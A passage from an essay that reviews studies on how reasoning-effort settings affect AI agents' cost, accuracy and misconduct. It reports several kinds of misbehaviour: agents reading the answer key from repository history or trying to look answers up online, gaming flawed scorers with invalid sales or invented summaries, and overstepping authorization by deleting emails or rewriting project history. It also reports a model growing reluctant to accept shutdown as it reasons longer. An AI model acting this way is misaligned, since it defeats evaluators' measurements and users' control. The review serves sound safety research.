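The match also holds for matters of judgement. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, asked 1,854 American adults which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a content policy. When the posts were equally offensive in their choice of slur, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, and three AI models used many more tokens. Token counts are a poor way to compare different models, however. Grok 4 averaged about 1,600 reasoning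 tokens per pair and o3 about 300, which doesn't mean the choice was five times as hard for Grok.

These studies vary the problem, so they show that tokens and response times both follow task demand, but not that either measures exertion. In Maramotti and colleagues' Stroop experiment, people answered faster when they tried as hard as they could than when they were relaxed, even though the task was the same. A model at a higher effort setting usually writes more and takes longer. So human response times and reasoning tokens can both rise with difficulty, yet move in opposite directions when someone asks for more effort.

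Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting affects the match between a model's reasoning and people's response times. They ran two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six types of problem at low, medium and high effort. The average correlation hardly changed between settings. They conclude that training fixes how a model divides its reasoning between problems, and that the setting only caps the total.

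Their evidence for this is limited, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the number of tokens was almost the same at low and high effort. The statistical tests leaned towards no effect but were inconclusive. A stronger setting might not have changed the correlations either. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of tokens and response times, and if high effort multiplied the length *C* of every answer's reasoning by the same number *k*, then

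log(*kC*) = log *k* + log *C*.

Adding the same constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, leaves a correlation unchanged. The model's correlation with people would therefore be the same whether the effort setting did nothing or made the model write ten times as much about everything.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of useful work. MIT News reports that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, which suggests that much of the computation happens elsewhere in the model. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had another AI model delete repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. Much of that reasoning was unnecessary on a set of software repairs, where deleting 41% of it left the success rate at about 89%. Deleting all of it reduced the rate to 73%.

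Short reasoning is just as ambiguous, because it may show only that the model stopped sooner, not that it worked more efficiently (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026). No token count can show that a model is averse to effort, because that would require evidence that it gives up something it values to avoid the work.

### What changes when effort goes up

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of what the effort setting does. The study tested eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks and repairs to real software. Higher effort usually raised the overall success rate, but on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On the software repairs, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24 a task, and the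 number of calls the agent made to the model rose from about 15 to 28.

An agent that weighed effort against reward perfectly would not put extra effort into these tasks, but only if it knew it had already succeeded. If it didn't know, checking again would be reasonable when computation is cheap. Much of the extra work was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so some of the checking didn't help.

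The models were bad at judging how much effort a task needed. When Sun and colleagues let them choose an effort level from the task description, their choices did not consistently work better than levels picked at random. In EVC theory, people match control to what a task requires, but the effort setting seems to work more like a multiplier that applies to easy and hard tasks alike.

More effort sometimes went with worse results. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on the command-line tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. Each task ran only once per level, so the difference may be luck. In a check with four runs per task, such failures were about as common as expected by chance.

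Turning reasoning off, the lowest effort setting, can make an agent do more. On tasks it solved at every effort level, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. Zeng and colleagues found something similar on customer-service tasks for a shop and on software repairs, where Kimi K3 wrote about 12 times as much in its replies and tool calls with reasoning off as at low effort. An agent that doesn't think before acting may have to find its way by trial and error. Replacing reasoning with tool calls works against mildness, because a tool call might change a company's files and reasoning alone doesn't.

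Zeng and colleagues found diminishing returns above low effort. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but did not measurably improve at maximum effort. The model used more tokens at maximum effort than at high effort, and 81% of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same. At higher effort, the model took fewer wrong turns but repeated itself more.

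### Searching further, finding the answer key

If the case for mild optimization is right, an agent that searches harder will find more plans that score well for the wrong reasons. Sun and colleagues came across a clear example in SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software projects. Some of the test's software folders still contained the project's history, including the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 of 44 (75.0%) at extra-high effort, with one run per task at each setting.

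The researchers then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. The agent still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort, but the block stopped it. The next table shows the share of tasks that each of four models solved before and after these changes.

| Model | Original, low effort | Original, highest effort tested | Corrected, low effort | Corrected, highest effort tested |
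|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 no longer did better at high effort once they could not access the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still did better at high effort, but by less than before. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, but all eight models in the study did worse in the corrected version at their highest effort.

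It is debatable whether looking up the repair was misconduct. A programmer who found that a colleague had already fixed the fault would be right to use the fix. The people running the test wanted to know whether the agent could repair the software itself, but the score only measured whether the software worked. The agent exploited that difference much more often when it worked harder, as the theory predicts. The increase from seven tasks to 33 is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model and one kind of shortcut.

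This result also complicates a sensible way to save money. Sun and colleagues suggest starting every task at the lowest effort and rerunning it at the highest only if it fails an outside check. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time this way, compared with 83.0% when it ran every task at the highest effort tested, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Some of the gain in success probably comes from having a second try. The method resembles satisficing, but it reserves high effort for tasks that the agent has already failed at low effort, where it has the most to gain from a shortcut. If the check is flawed, the agent may find the flaw on its second, high-effort attempt.

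### Does more effort mean more rule-breaking?

Looking up an answer may be harmless, so tests in which the agent clearly shouldn't take the shortcut provide better evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such tests for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an agent must summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the scoring program accepts an invented summary.

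All six models tested at both high and low effort exploited the flaws more often at high effort. If effort made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six doing so. But the models faced the same tasks and some came from the same company, so they aren't six independent tests. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, and every model exploited the flaws less often with more effort in at least one setting. For instance, with more reasoning, the two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

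Training had a clearer effect than the effort setting. The same researchers compared four pairs of open models, each with one version from before reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and one from after. The later version exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often. Running a trained model at low effort does not undo that training.

Other tests found little or no effect of effort. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do more than their user has allowed, such as deleting emails when the user only asked which ones to delete. The researchers ran four models at two effort levels on 286 tasks, using three versions of the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With 3,432 runs at each level, the study would probably have detected a change of three percentage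 points in the average.

Results varied around that average. Higher effort reduced overstepping by GPT-5.6 Sol and increased it for Claude Sonnet 5, although no single combination of model and software changed significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Both the lowest rate of any combination (10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol) and the highest (26.6%, for GLM-5.3) occurred at high effort. Choosing the right model would do more to keep an agent within its instructions than choosing a low effort setting.

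Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, found no rule-breaking in 840 runs. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did routine jobs such as coding invoices, at either low or maximum effort. The goal was to complete every item, but one item could be completed only with a forbidden tool, which the agents never used. With 95% confidence, the rates of rule-breaking at the two effort levels differ by at most 4.3 percentage points for one version and 6.4 for the other.

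This is good news about the models but only weak evidence about the effect of effort. If a model never breaks a rule at maximum effort, lowering the effort can't reduce its misconduct. The rules were also explicit and the work was easy, so even at maximum effort the typical run used fewer than 500 reasoning tokens.

A milder kind of excess is changing code that already works. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, rising with each effort level to 65.8% at extra-high effort. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low effort made agents less inclined to act, but the difference is well within the margin of error of about seven points.

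Instructions had a much larger effect on the same model. When told to edit the code, it left working code alone in only 36.5% of cases. When told to reproduce the fault first and do nothing if the fault was gone, it did so in 88.5%. However, the second instruction also made the model too passive when an earlier repair had been wrong or incomplete. It made no real change in 93.6% of those cases, up from 77.3% when it was given only the fault report.

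### Initiative and stated wishes

Whether an agent seems mild can depend on what a test counts as good behaviour. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small teams where one member causes a problem. Moving from the default setting to high effort raised the overall scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. On average, models scored 8.4 points higher on taking initiative, which includes noticing an unassigned job and doing it without being asked. They also gave in to pressure more at high effort.

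Taking on a neglected job usually helps a team, but Zhang and colleagues were worried about agents that act without being asked. If higher effort makes agents more likely to do unassigned work, whether that improves their conduct depends on how much freedom the user meant to give them. A lower effort setting might make an agent less likely to interfere but also less likely to help.

An older paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025), examined what models say they want by asking them multiple-choice questions, such as how they felt about a plan to unplug them. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. On most of the other safety questions, longer reasoning made no clear difference.

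The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is large enough to suggest a real change in its answers. With no reasoning, it tended to deny having any feelings on the subject. With long reasoning, it often described a reluctance to stop while doubting whether that reluctance was real. This shows that a model can answer the same question differently when it thinks for longer, but not that it would resist being turned off. All three models are also several generations old, and the direction of the effect differed between them.

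### Why less effort can mean less care

Thinking helps an agent to find shortcuts, but it also helps it to notice that a shortcut is wrong. These effects work against each other. If *f* is the chance that the agent finds a shortcut and *t* is the chance that it takes one it has found, the chance of misconduct is *f* × *t*. More effort should raise *f*, but it may lower *t*. Suppose that two models behave identically at low effort and differ in how much they reconsider at high effort:

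| | Finds the shortcut | Takes it once found | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, low effort | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Careful model, high effort | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Careless model, high effort | 60% | 40% | 24% |

The average at high effort is 15%, the same as at low effort, although one model behaves much better and the other much worse. Something like this could explain why effort made no difference on average in Zhang and colleagues' test while individual models moved in different directions. It would also explain why agents used the answer key so often at high effort, since finding it took some searching and they had little reason to think that using it was wrong.

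Xu and Wu's office tasks give limited evidence on each of the two chances separately. In one version, an agent could learn that the forbidden tool counted towards its target only by looking up how the company calculated completion. Agents found this out in 61% of runs at low effort and 84% at maximum effort, usually after they had set the impossible item aside. In 30 runs across all versions, the agent learned that the tool counted while it could still use it, and 28 of those runs were at maximum effort. More effort therefore exposed the agents to more temptation, which they resisted every time.

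The 28 refusals don't prove that *t* is zero, because an agent that gave in 10% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing 28 times in a row. The two runs at low effort are far too few to show whether an agent at low effort would resist as well.

Other evidence suggests that agents that reason very little are more easily drawn into bad choices. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how agents respond to features that can sway a choice without changing the options, such as a preselected default. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to these nudges but raised the cost considerably. When GPT-5 faced a default option, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort.

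On the information account, a person who lacks the capacity to think a decision through follows their own default. An agent at minimal effort may do the same, except that someone else can set its default. If a website has preselected the most expensive insurance, the agent may buy it. Sticking to the default looks restrained, but its safety depends on who chose the default.

Higher effort doesn't guarantee care either. In Wu and colleagues' study, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the only model whose teamwork score fell at high effort, and it read less of the team's shared files than at the default setting. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project. It passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a record it was supposed to preserve.

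A low setting is therefore most likely to make an agent milder when harmful shortcuts take some searching and ordinary solutions come easily. It limits how far the agent searches but doesn't make its aims milder. It offers little protection when the harmful plan is the first one the agent thinks of, because rejecting that plan takes more thought. For example, deleting the emails is an obvious way to help someone tidy an inbox, and an agent has to stop and consider what the user asked for to realize that it should only make a list. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. However, the agents chose whether to ask, so the more cautious ones may have behaved better anyway.
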